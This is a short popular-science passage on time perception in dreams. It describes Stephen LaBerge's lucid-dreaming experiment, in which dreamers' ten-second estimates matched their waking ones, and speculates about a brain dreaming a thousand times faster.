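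Dreams also suggest that the brain doesn't need outside events to set its pace. In the 1980s, the psychologist Stephen LaBerge asked people who knew they were dreaming to estimate ten seconds, marking the beginning and end with prearranged eye movements. Their estimates were about as long as those they made when awake. The experiment measured judged rather than felt duration, but it gives no sign that the mind's pace drifts when it loses contact with the world. If someone's brain could dream 1,000 times faster, the dreamer wouldn't have to wait for slow outside events, although signals from a body running at normal speed would still arrive late.
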